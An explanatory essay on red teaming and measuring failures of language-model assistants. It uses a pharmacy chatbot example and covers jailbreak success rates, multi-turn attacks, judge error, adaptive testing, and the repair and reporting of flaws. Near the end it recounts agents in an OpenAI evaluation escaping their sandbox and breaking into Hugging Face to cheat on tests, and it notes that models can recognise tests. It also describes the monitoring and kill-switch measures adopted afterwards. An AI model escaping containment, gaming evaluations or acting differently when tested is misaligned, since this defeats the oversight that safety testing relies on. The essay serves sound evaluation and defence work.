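If red teamers find one answer that tells a parent to give double the correct dose, they have shown that the assistant can make that error. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this use of red teaming an "existence proof". If the harm is bad enough, a single example justifies a repair. But it doesn't show whether one parent in ten or one in a million will get such an answer.

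Microsoft recommends a first round of manual red teaming before systematic measurement, because developers need to know what to count. Suppose a tester notices that the assistant doubles the dose when she gives the child's weight in pounds. She tries ten more questions in pounds, and eight fail. That 80 percent failure rate applies only to questions in pounds. If one parent in 50 uses pounds, this weakness causes errors in about 1.6 percent of all questions about children's doses.

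To measure the whole problem, the developers first need a definition of failure, such as any dose that differs from the official table by more than a tenth. They then need questions like the ones parents ask, so they might draw 400 at random from a trial with real parents. A pharmacist marks the replies and finds 12 wrong, or 3 percent. With a sample of this size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6 to 5.2 percent. Questions in pounds would account for only six or seven of the 12 errors, so the red team has reason to look for another cause.

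### What a clean run rules out

If a failure has probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of avoiding it *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, provided the attempts are independent. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a failure has a 1 percent chance of occurring on each attempt, the probability of seeing it at least once in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. A team that makes 100 attempts will therefore miss the failure more than a third of the time. The table applies the formula to other failure rates and gives the number of failures the pharmacy could expect each month if patients used the assistant 500,000 times a month.

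| True failure rate | Chance of seeing it in 20 attempts | In 100 attempts | In 300 attempts | Expected failures a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 88% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 50,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 18% | 63% | 95% | 5,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 10% | 26% | 500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 1% | 3% | 50 |

The same formula applies to a clean test. If the true failure rate were 1 percent, 300 attempts would all be clean only about 5 percent of the time. After 300 clean attempts, the pharmacy can be 95 percent confident that the rate is no higher than about 1 percent. In general, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. The 20 clean attempts with the pharmacy's dose calculator are too few for this shortcut, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of 14 percent.

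To rule out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 in this way, the pharmacy would need about 30,000 clean attempts. It can find a problem with fewer attempts by testing where it expects trouble. Suppose all 50 of the monthly failures occur among 10,000 questions about children's doses. The failure rate among those questions is 0.5 percent, so testing 300 of them would reveal the problem 78 percent of the time. If the team drew its 300 questions from all uses of the assistant, it would find the problem only 3 percent of the time. Red teams can find rare failures because they guess where to look, but this also makes the failure rates they measure higher than those in ordinary use.

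It is easy to run tests that are not independent. Suppose a system always answers one question in 100 wrong and the other 99 right. Its average failure rate is 1 percent, but a tester who asks one of the safe questions 300 times will never see a failure. She learns a lot about that question but almost nothing about the others.

A clean result is also weaker evidence if the developers used the same tests to guide their changes. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's shortform*, raises this objection to Anthropic's account of testing Claude 4. Anthropic ran the same tests on many snapshots of the model during training and used the results to guide the training. If a company keeps training until most tests pass and then releases the model, the released model will pass most tests whether or not the underlying problem is gone. The pharmacy would make the same mistake if it edited its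 system prompt until all 300 test questions came out right and then reported zero failures in 300. It needs a second set of questions that the developers have never seen.

### Why an attacker breaks the arithmetic

These calculations treat each use as a random draw. That is a reasonable approximation for patients, who don't choose their words to make the assistant fail. A thief who wants it to fail reads each reply and changes her next message accordingly. Once she finds wording that works, she can use it again or publish it. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 ordinary uses may occur nearly every time for somebody who knows how to cause it.

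An attacker can succeed just by sending the same prompt many times. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 harmful requests written by Chu and colleagues and sent them unaltered to a small version of Meta's Llama 2. Chu and colleagues had reported that 31 percent of these prompts succeeded on a single attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues collected 50 replies to each prompt, with the model set to choose its words very randomly, and at least one reply counted as a success for 83 percent of the prompts. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in Chu and colleagues' study had scored 88 percent on the same model. The two teams used different judges, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but much of the success of seemingly clever attacks may come from repeated attempts.

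Real attackers also build up to a request over several messages. Cisco tested 15 commercial models with about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 multi-message attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). The attack success rate rose from about 18 percent with single prompts to 73 percent in conversations for Gemini 3 Pro, and from low single digits to nearly 25 percent for GPT-5.4. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly with single prompts but had the lowest rate of all in conversations, 7.89 percent according to Cisco's *Proprietary problems* (2026).

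The formula predicts part of the usual rise, because a conversation gives the attacker several chances. Extra chances can't explain why Nova 2 Lite did better in conversations than models that had beaten it on single prompts. A developer who chose a model by its single-prompt score could therefore choose the wrong one. Settings matter too, since turning on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast cut its rate in conversations roughly in half, by more than 40 percentage points.

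### When two attack success rates can be compared

People often use attack success rates to argue that one product is safer than another, or that a repair worked. Chouldechova and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft Research, argue that the evidence often doesn't support such claims. They say the two rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, and each must be a valid measurement of its quantity.

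Chouldechova and colleagues show how the first condition can fail, using a study by Huang and colleagues that compared two ways of attacking a larger version of Llama 2. The method Huang and colleagues developed, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89 percent of harmful requests, and an established method called GCG succeeded on 31 percent. But Generation Exploitation collected 8 replies to each request under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one. GCG got one reply per request. A request that works 1 percent of the time has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for the new drug and three-year survival for the old one.

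They then reran part of the experiment to see whether the settings themselves made the models less safe. For most settings, the chance that a single reply was harmful stayed at about 20 percent, but the chance of at least one harmful reply in 49 rose as the settings became more random. A simplified example shows how both can be true. Suppose one request succeeds 40 percent of the time and another never does, so the average is 20 percent. If more randomness changes those rates to 30 and 10 percent, the average stays the same, but an attacker with 49 attempts at each request will now almost certainly succeed with both instead of only the first.

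The second condition can fail because the prompts are poorly chosen. Chu and colleagues' "harmful" prompts include a request for tips on using adult dating apps, which doesn't violate any reasonable reading of a provider's policy. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of Chu and colleagues' ten prompts about political activities would clearly lead a model that complied with it to break OpenAI's rules. A high success rate on such prompts doesn't show that a model is unsafe.

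The judge can be wrong as well. Most large studies have a language model decide whether each attack succeeded. Let *α* be the true success rate, *T* the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *F* the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the reported rate will be

*Tα* + *F*(1 − *α*)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that attackers truly beat half the time, with a judge that is right about 80 percent of the replies from each. For the first system, *T* is 0.76 and *F* is 0.16, so the reported rate is 46 percent. For the second, they are 0.9 and 0.3, so the reported rate is 60 percent. The second system looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes about it. Andriushchenko and colleagues saw this kind of difference in practice, when their judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of replying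 for a harmful one but rarely made that mistake with other models.

The formula shows that a judge can greatly overstate the rate of a rare failure. If 1 percent of the pharmacy's dose answers are wrong, and a judge catches 90 percent of those but also flags 5 percent of the correct ones, the reported failure rate will be nearly 6 percent, and most of the flagged answers will be correct. A pharmacist should read the flagged answers and a sample of the others before anyone quotes the rate.

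The pharmacy can still compare two versions of its system to see whether a new system prompt helps. It can ask both versions the same questions, with the same number of attempts, settings and definition of failure. It should also have someone check the judge's accuracy on each version separately.

### Tests that choose the next test

A fixed set of questions makes such comparisons easier, but it can't adapt to what earlier answers reveal. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research, describes an automated system that uses the results so far to decide what to test in each new round. CART uses one model, the Challenger, to write tests and another, the Judge, to mark the replies of the Target, the model under test.

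The system begins by testing each of 12 kinds of risk once. After that, it mostly chooses what to test by Thompson sampling, a method for dividing effort between known weaknesses and unexplored areas. For each kind of risk, it draws a random number from the distribution Beta(*f* + 1, *n* − *f* + 1), where *n* is the number of tests so far and *f* is the number of failures. It then tests the risk with the highest number. For a risk with three failures in ten tests, the number is usually around a third. For a risk with no failures in a single test, the average is the same but the spread is much wider, so the system often chooses that risk too. For a risk with no failures in 30 tests, the average is about 3 percent, so the system rarely chooses it.

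In one run of 99 rounds, the first 12 tests found nothing. The thirteenth found a weakness in how the model handled a falsehood introduced earlier, and the system aimed 58 of the remaining 87 tests at the two weakest areas. A team that had stopped after 12 clean tests would have reported no failures.

Zhang and colleagues compared adaptive testing with sending each model the stored test questions. Adaptive testing found failures at a higher rate for every model that had both results. The difference was largest for agents, where the stored questions found almost no failures. The study lacks confidence intervals, and some comparisons have no stored-question result, so its evidence that adaptive testing finds more failures is stronger than its evidence for the size of the difference.

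Zhang and colleagues warn that their failure rates describe what the search found, not how often failures occur in real use, because the system deliberately concentrates its tests where it has already found failures. The rates also varied with the models used to write and judge the tests. With Kimi K2.6 as the only target, they tried seven models as Challenger and the same seven as Judge, in all 49 combinations. The measured failure rate ranged from 8.1 percent, with Gemini writing the tests and Claude judging, to 77.0 percent, with GPT writing them and Gemini judging. When the seven judges instead marked Kimi's replies to the same stored questions, their rates ranged only from 0 to 5.5 percent.

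The choice of Challenger accounted for 73.9 percent of the variation among the 49 runs, and the choice of Judge by itself for 5.6 percent. The rest came from particular pairings, though some of that may be chance because each pairing was run only once. So when an adaptive test finds few failures, the target may be robust or the Challenger may be weak.

More testing doesn't remove this ambiguity. With GPT as the Challenger, the failure rate under each Judge changed by no more than 1.5 percentage points between 225 and 285 tests, but the rates settled anywhere from 27.7 to 77.0 percent, depending on the Judge. A narrow margin of error means that repeating the test would probably give a similar result, not that the result applies to the pharmacy's patients.

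### What should count as passing

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) sets out how the company thinks developers should design and report safety tests. Anthropic concedes that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built. It wants tests to measure whether the model did the right thing with a given input, including inputs from people who mean no harm but could easily be harmed, such as someone asking for the appropriate dose of a drug.

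Counting refusals isn't enough to answer this question. Anthropic points out that a model could refuse every question about suicide and score well without helping anyone. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that the company considers "simply declining to engage" with somebody in crisis a failure in its own right. It therefore recommends measuring over-refusal as well as compliance with harmful requests, much as the pharmacy did with its self-harm safeguard.

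Anthropic makes a similar case against single-prompt tests. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, describes its example of a user who asks for help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question may look harmless, but together they amount to planning a romance scam. Anthropic has another model play the user so it can base each message on the last reply. The whole conversation fails if any reply is inappropriate.

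This rule changes the failure rate even if the model stays the same. If each reply independently has a 1 percent chance of being bad, a conversation with five replies has a 4.9 percent chance of failing. A report should therefore make clear whether it counts replies or conversations. Models were also poor stand-ins for real patients in the Oxford trial, so the pharmacy's simulated conversations can't replace tests with parents.

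Most of this is advice based on Anthropic's experience rather than a new experiment. Cisco's tests support the part about conversations, since the ranking of models changed when attackers could continue after a refusal.

### What could support a release decision

The pharmacy's managers may find this unhelpful, because they still have to decide whether to launch. They can reasonably reply that they need enough evidence for a decision, not proof that the assistant is safe. Waiting for proof would mean never launching, and patients who can't reach a pharmacist also lose something by waiting.

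OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes one such combination. The company runs fixed tests for known problems, monitors its models during training and real work, and has AI agents search for ways to make them misbehave. When the agents expose a gap in the fixed tests, staff check the finding and write a fixed test for it. OpenAI bases release decisions on all of this evidence together because the fixed tests cover only known problems, monitoring may take a long time to catch a rare failure, and a search by agents doesn't show how common a failure is.

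However, a combination of methods still needs an argument for what its results show. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for publishing test results without explaining why those results indicate safety. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests reading a safety test as scientists read a paper, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. For each serious harm, the pharmacy could write down the claim it needs to make and the evidence that would support it.

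| Harm | Evidence before release | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose for a child | Ordinary code supplies every dose. If the pharmacy sets a limit of 1 in 1,000, it needs about 3,000 varied dose questions with no errors. | A pharmacist reads a random sample of dose conversations each week, and one confirmed error suspends the feature. |
| Stranger sees a prescription | The code refuses the request even when testers make the model ask for the wrong record. Skilled attackers then fail to find another way in. | The site locks out accounts that repeatedly request other people's records. |
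| Missed hint of self-harm, or needless refusal | Testers measure both rates on whole conversations. | Staff review a sample of both refused and completed conversations. |

The evidence on prescriptions depends on code that blocks the request whatever the model writes, and the red team's job is to look for a mistake in the reasoning that the code will always do so. A failure rate isn't used as evidence here because an attacker would make any measured rate meaningless.

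A gradual launch can reveal failures that no affordable test would. If the pharmacy first opens the assistant to 2 percent of its expected traffic, the assistant will get 10,000 uses in a month. A failure that happens on average once in 10,000 uses then has a 63 percent chance of occurring at least once that month, though the pharmacy will learn of it only if somebody notices.

Failures are hard to notice at scale. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess each conversation for misuse just after replying. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1 percent of conversations, Claude Fable 5 caught 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones. Since June 2026, the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods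 had not identified. The figures compare Claude with another classifier, so they leave out any harm that both missed. At the pharmacy, a 1 percent rate would produce about 5,000 false alarms a month at full traffic, and a misuse monitor isn't designed to flag a polite conversation that ends in the wrong dose.

Monitoring is also a way to check whether test results apply to real use. Models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently. Anthropic warns in its 2026 risk report that this could weaken the evidence from behavioural tests, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. OpenAI found that models prone to reasoning about tests respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. Tests may therefore be more reliable for choosing between two models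 than for predicting how often either will fail.

Unlike testing, monitoring reveals a failure only after it has affected a patient. That may be acceptable for a needless refusal, which staff can follow up with a phone call, but not for a child's overdose. If the code and the tests can't bring the risk of an overdose low enough, the pharmacy can launch the assistant without the dosing feature and refer parents who ask about doses to a pharmacist.

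## How a failure found in testing becomes a fix

In 8 of 20 test attempts, the finished site told a pregnant patient that ibuprofen was fine, even with the pharmacy's own safeguards on. Ibuprofen late in pregnancy can harm the baby's kidneys and circulation, and a patient has little reason to doubt the answer. The managers shouldn't launch the site until someone fixes this.

### From a bad answer to its cause

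Suppose the tester who found the failure was playing a woman 30 weeks pregnant. She mentioned the pregnancy in her first message and a headache in her second. In her third, she asked whether she could take ibuprofen for the headache, and the assistant said yes.

Her report needs the whole conversation, because the last question looks harmless by itself. It also needs the filter settings, the versions of the model, system prompt and leaflets, and the endpoint, which is the address she sent her messages to (the website's or the provider's). *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) recommends checking that an application's logs record prompts, model versions and outputs in enough detail for an investigation, without exposing protected data. The pharmacy should also log which leaflet passages the search returned, because a developer who sees only the wrong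 answer might blame the model.

A developer repeats the conversation 20 times on a private copy of the site and gets 8 failures again. She then changes one detail at a time. The failure still occurs when she replaces the headache with a backache, but it disappears when the patient mentions her pregnancy and ibuprofen in the same message.

Before looking further, the team should judge how serious the failure is. Suppose people use the assistant 500,000 times a month, and one in 200 of those uses is a question about ibuprofen from somebody who is pregnant. At a failure rate of 40 percent, about 1,000 patients a month would get the wrong answer, even if nobody attacked the site. Zhou advises organisations to decide in advance which test results will block a release, require further review or start an incident response. The pharmacy might decide to block the launch for any confirmed failure that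 could put someone in hospital. It is easier to agree on such a rule before anyone has announced a launch date.

To find the cause, Zhou divides an application into three layers. The guardrail layer controls what the application may accept and produce, the orchestration layer assembles the prompt and retrieves documents, and the system layer controls what the user sees and what the logs record. The pharmacy's developer runs the conversation with the system prompt but without leaflets, and the assistant gives the wrong answer only once in 20 attempts. The developer then finds in the logs that the search used only the patient's latest message, which did not mention pregnancy, so it returned the passage on headaches instead of the one on pregnancy. When the developer adds the pregnancy passage by hand, all 20 answers are correct. The fault is in the orchestration layer, which the pharmacy controls.

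### Choosing the repair

A developer usually has several ways to reduce a failure, and the quickest is rarely the most reliable. The table gives a rough comparison.

| Mitigation | Who can make it | Speed | Reliability | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | The developer | Hours to weeks | High for anything the code fully controls | Can mishandle cases the programmer didn't foresee |
| Permissions | The developer | Hours to days | High, because they limit the damage whatever the model writes | Some features may stop working |
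| Content filter | The provider, sometimes with settings for the developer | Minutes for a setting, weeks for a new filter | Moderate, since new wording can get past it | Blocks some harmless requests |
| System prompt | The developer | Minutes | Uncertain, especially against an attacker | Can cause over-refusal and change unrelated answers |
| Retraining | The provider, or a developer who runs its own model | Weeks to months | Can help with many wordings at once, but guarantees nothing | Can make other answers worse, for every customer |
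| Dropping the feature | The developer | Minutes to hours | Complete for that feature | Patients lose the feature and may ask a worse source |

Permissions can't stop the assistant from giving bad advice about ibuprofen, though they would stop it from opening a stranger's prescription. A filter that blocked every message about medicines in pregnancy would prevent the error but also turn away a woman asking about folic acid. Retraining would take too long and wouldn't address the cause, since the model nearly always answers correctly without the leaflets.

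The developers therefore change the code so that the search uses the whole conversation. Whenever the search returns a passage about a medicine, the code will also add the pregnancy section of the same leaflet. If the site were already live, they could first spend a few minutes adding a line to the system prompt that refers every question about pregnancy to a pharmacist. They would need to remove the line later, or the assistant would keep refusing questions it can answer well.

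### Checking the repair and keeping the test

The developers repeat the original conversation and get 20 correct answers. This shows little about other patients, so a colleague who didn't write the repair prepares variants. In some, the patient says she is "expecting", misspells ibuprofen, uses a brand name or mentions her pregnancy ten messages earlier. Even 300 varied conversations without a failure would not rule out a failure rate of about 1 percent, or 25 wrong answers a month if patients ask 2,500 such questions. The developers therefore make the page display the leaflet's pregnancy warning beside every answer about ibuprofen, whatever the model writes.

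The colleague also tests harmless requests, including one from a man who mentions that his wife is pregnant and asks about ibuprofen for his own back. The old search did not account for the pregnancy, but the new one finds the pregnancy warning, and in 6 of 20 attempts the assistant now tells him not to take ibuprofen. The developers add an instruction to ask who will take the medicine when this is unclear. They then repeat all the tests, because the new instruction could have weakened the original fix.

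Zhou's framework divides red teaming into an exploration stage, in which people or automated attackers look for failures, and a consolidation stage, in which the team sorts the successful attacks by importance and turns some of them into reproducible regression tests. The application has to pass these tests again whenever the provider or model version, the system prompt, the method of ranking search results, or a large part of the document library changes.

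The pharmacy needs two tests for the ibuprofen failure. One checks that the search returns the pregnancy section. Ordinary code can do this in a fraction of a second and give the same result every time. This test would catch problems that developers are unlikely to anticipate, such as the search no longer finding the section because the leaflet's publisher has renamed it "If you are expecting a baby".

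The other test runs the whole conversation. As Zhou recommends, it checks that the answer still meets the stated conditions, in this case that it advises against ibuprofen, without requiring the same wording as before. An occasional failure can occur by chance even if nothing has changed, so a sensible rule would be to follow one failure with another 100 runs and a pharmacist's review.

Zhou warns that fixed test suites become stale as models and patterns of use change, so the red team has to keep exploring. The framework draws on earlier research, regulators' guidance and experience with an assistant in a clinical research platform, so it is a practical design for keeping old failures from returning unnoticed, but not evidence of how many failures the design prevents.

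The pharmacy can close the report once the repair is live and the tests are in the suite. The report should name who made the repair and who checked it. If the managers accept a remaining risk, the report should also record who made that decision and why.

### Why findings go unfixed

All of this assumes that the organisation wants to hear about the failure. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who red teamed generative AI or worked closely with those who did. The participants included company testers, outside contractors, engineers, a product manager and university researchers. Ren and colleagues recruited them through professional and social networks and referrals, then looked for patterns in the interview transcripts.

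The most common problem was that red teaming started too late. Eleven participants described red teaming that began after the software was built, and four described it starting just before release. By then, a serious finding may force the company to redo expensive work and delay the launch. One contractor recalled that on the fifth day of testing, his boss hinted that the testers should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later.

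Another contractor's team tested an AI weather prediction system and found a way to pause the sensors that supplied its data. According to the contractor, company leaders were furious and ordered the team to stop its attacks. The defenders could not fix the flaw because it came from the system's basic design. The pharmacy's search problem would have been similarly hard to fix if the developers had bought a search service that accepted only one message at a time.

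Some organisations tested only what a regulator might check. One participant, an outside expert on a government chatbot, received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of them. Such a test would miss the ibuprofen failure, because the dangerous answer contains no sensitive terms. An engineer at an e-commerce company said that her firm aimed to be the second least compliant in AI safety, since regulators would probably punish only the worst.

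The testers also tended to have little power. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers. Another red team was made up of four part-time interns. A senior engineer could dismiss an intern's report as unrealistic, especially if the intern couldn't reproduce the failure on demand.

The study shows several ways a finding can fail to lead to a fix, but 17 interviews can't show how often each one happens. More than half of the participants had under a year of red teaming experience, and only a few described pressure from managers. Ren and colleagues didn't hear the managers' side. The keyword lists reflect Chinese regulation. Not every organisation behaved badly, and one company testing an AI therapy product arranged for human counsellors to help test users who showed signs of distress.

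Ren and colleagues recommend starting red teaming earlier and basing it on research with users. They haven't tested whether this leads to more repairs, but it is plausible that earlier changes take less effort. If a pharmacist had asked how the search handles earlier messages while the developers were still designing it, the developers could have changed the design in an afternoon. They would be much more reluctant to change it two days before launch.

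### Whether red teamers should also fix what they find

Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that at Microsoft, the red team finds failures and the product teams fix them. The argument for separating these jobs is that people who design a defence struggle to attack it with an open mind, and may not want it to fail. A university researcher in Ren and colleagues' study said that red teamers who know how a model was trained look for flaws suggested by that training, which makes them less creative. A specialist red team can also test more products if it doesn't spend weeks fixing each one.

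The division can leave nobody responsible for the result. The red team may consider its work finished when it delivers a report, while the product team may not know what the alarming conversations listed in it have in common. Majumdar and colleagues therefore want a dedicated blue team of defenders to work with the red team until the product is retired. They see red teaming as working together to learn what could lead to failure, without assigning blame.

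At some companies, the same people test a system and recommend fixes. One engineer told Ren and colleagues that her team divides up the day's simulated attacks, then reports where and how to fix the problems it finds. This saves time when the tester understands the code. But the person who suggests a fix may later decide whether it works, and she may test only the cases she had in mind when she suggested it.

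The best reason for separating red teamers from the people who make repairs applies more to checking a repair than to designing one. A red teamer who has spent two days on the ibuprofen failure probably knows more about it than anyone else, and keeping her away from the repair would waste that knowledge. But someone else should write the variants that test the repair. The pharmacy's two web developers can't form separate departments, but one can make the repair while the other tries to break it, and a pharmacist can decide which answers are acceptable.

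### Reporting a flaw to the provider

The rented model misses hints of self-harm, and only its provider can fix that, so the pharmacy has to report the failure. In August 2024, DEF CON held an exercise in reporting flaws in a model. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the exercise from the viewpoint of the panel that judged the reports. The target was OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a separate filter for harmful requests and replies. The institute published documentation that made deliberately ambitious claims about what the system was meant to do, and participants had to show that the system did not meet them. The panel judged whether each flaw mattered, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the documentation.

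The 495 participants filed 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 in prize money. The panel sent most reports back at the first stage of review, most often because they gave one example of a known kind of failure and no evidence of a systematic flaw. To keep people interested, it began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic failure. It received so many jailbreaks that it had stopped accepting them for the $50 prize by the end of the first day. One security engineer first submitted single jailbreaks and was frustrated when the panel rejected them. After several discussions with its members, he learned to demonstrate systematic failures and eventually earned $2,350.

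The reports also revealed a mistake in the exercise's setup. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the software sent the request back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse it, instead of returning a fixed refusal. This made the system easier to jailbreak than the organisers expected. The participants could not see this setting. An outsider can often prove that a product fails without being able to tell which layer is at fault, so the provider has to be willing to investigate.

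The exercise gives more evidence about how to judge reports than about how to get flaws repaired, because the panel was deciding whether to change OLMo's documentation, not the model itself. The exercise's definition of a flaw also depends on what the developer has promised. The pharmacy could report the missed hints of self-harm as a broken promise, but not the wrong paracetamol doses, which its provider never claimed to prevent. A provider could therefore reduce the number of valid reports by promising less.

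Nearly two years later, reporting was still disorganised. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by AI developers, security organisations and public databases. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or which channel to use for a particular flaw. Google divided prompt attacks into four categories but accepted only three in its vulnerability programme, and sent reports of harmful content elsewhere. Only 3 of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports.

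The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. A short form encourages people to report but can leave out details the developer needs. AI developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw, they need to know which model and version the reporter used, how they accessed it and where they were, since laws differ by location. Most forms asked only for the model's name or left the other details to an open text box. If the pharmacy reported only that "the chatbot" had missed a suicidal patient, the provider couldn't tell whether to examine the model, the filter or the pharmacy's system prompt.

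Recipients also don't routinely share what they learn. If a jailbreak works on models from five companies, the person who found it may have to fill in five different forms. Longpre and colleagues built a reporting form called FLARE-AI to reduce this work. It chooses later questions based on earlier answers, has only six required fields, and can send one report to several developers and databases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped to develop it, so their staff are more likely to be able to use the reports. FLARE-AI was still an early demonstration when they described it, and it can't make a provider repair a flaw.

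The pharmacy's report on self-harm should therefore describe tests run on the rented model without the pharmacy's system prompt and leaflets. It should include the exact inputs and outputs, the model version, the endpoint and filter settings, the failure rate of 7 in 20, and which of the provider's claims the results contradict. The developers should use made-up conversations so that no patient's words leave the pharmacy. They should also keep their safeguard in place until a new version of the model passes their tests.

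### A failure that no planned test found

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and, in most cases, from each other. They escaped these controls and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, mainly to look for ways to cheat on the test. The test was designed to measure the agents' hacking skills, not to reveal whether they would attack a real company.

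According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), there was a warning in late May, when an internal team saw an agent communicate without authorisation and reach the internet. The leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July could have stopped the tests, but they didn't know how significant the May finding was. Their staff closed a known weakness, rebuilt the affected service and let the tests resume. This fixed only part of the problem, and the agents regained internet access within days.

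OpenAI first paused research jobs involving its most advanced models if they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet, then decided one by one which could safely resume. It also paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models intended for release, as OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains. The company began requiring stronger sandboxes for any job that runs code written by a model, and it redesigned its networks so that breaking one component shouldn't by itself give an agent access to the internet.

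OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which had covered many training runs but not the tests involved in the incident. If the monitors detect a probable breach of a critical security boundary, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the models it watches. New incident rules also specify when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. These rules address the failure to act on the warnings in May.

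OpenAI turned the incident into tests, much as Zhou recommends. One measures how often a model attacks the infrastructure around it during the same kind of evaluation. That rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the system prompt and surrounding software of the public version of ChatGPT. OpenAI had left out such protections partly to find out what its models could do. If the original rate were 5 percent, a hundredfold reduction would still leave an attack in one run in 2,000. A company that tests thousands of agents without their usual protections therefore needs containment that works even when the models misbehave.

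OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The replay is a useful regression test but weak evidence that the system would catch new kinds of failure, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors.

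A new failure in September gave better evidence. A model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The monitoring worked this time, although the improved isolation had failed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it investigated and closed the gap.

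By November, OpenAI had decided to train its most advanced models without live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes separate safety reviews before a research model is released to employees and then to the public. The company also has teams of its strongest models continually try to escape their containment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring companies to document their safety measures before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's long-term aim is for each document to be a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable.

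OpenAI's new Control Room system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt, according to The Insider's Russian news report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Every research job has its own identifier, and the software that runs the model must get permission from Control Room before producing a reply. Control Room denies permission if someone has stopped the job. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores earlier permissions. If Control Room breaks down, the most advanced research models stop too.

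Nearly all the evidence that these changes work comes from OpenAI. In November the company agreed to give four outside organisations access to its internal models and safeguards, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of them, METR, will assess the monitoring of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The same week, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents in which the company lost control of its models.

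## Whether repeated attack and repair makes a system safer

Some repairs last. The pharmacy's search now uses the whole conversation, so it no longer matters whether a patient mentions her pregnancy in the same message as ibuprofen. Repairs to a language model are less predictable. If the provider trains its model on 50 veiled hints of self-harm, the model may get better at recognizing such hints in general, or it may improve only on hints that resemble those 50.

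Optimists about break-fix cycles expect each round to remove some weaknesses and make the next attack harder. Sceptics expect developers to patch one example after another while attackers move on to new ones. Experiments partly support both views, and a theorem limits what the optimists can hope for.

### What the theory rules out

The theorem in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) concerns kinds of behaviour, such as rudeness, and depends on several assumptions. People often summarise it more broadly, as the claim that if a model can produce an output at all, some long enough prompt will draw it out.

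Wolf and colleagues treat a model as a mixture of two parts, one that behaves badly in some respect and one that behaves well:

*P* = *αP*₋ + (1 − *α*)*P*₊

Here *P* is the probability the model gives to any piece of text, *P*₋ is the badly behaved part, and *α* is that part's share before anyone has typed anything. Safety training makes *α* small, but a prompt can raise it again. If the text so far looks like something the bad part would write, the model's next words will resemble the bad part's too. Suppose each sentence typical of the bad part multiplies the odds in its favour by about *e*^*β*. After *n* sentences the odds are roughly *αe*^(*βn*), so the bad part takes over when *n* passes about

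ln(1/*α*) / *β*

The full theorem adds a term for how completely the attacker wants it to take over.

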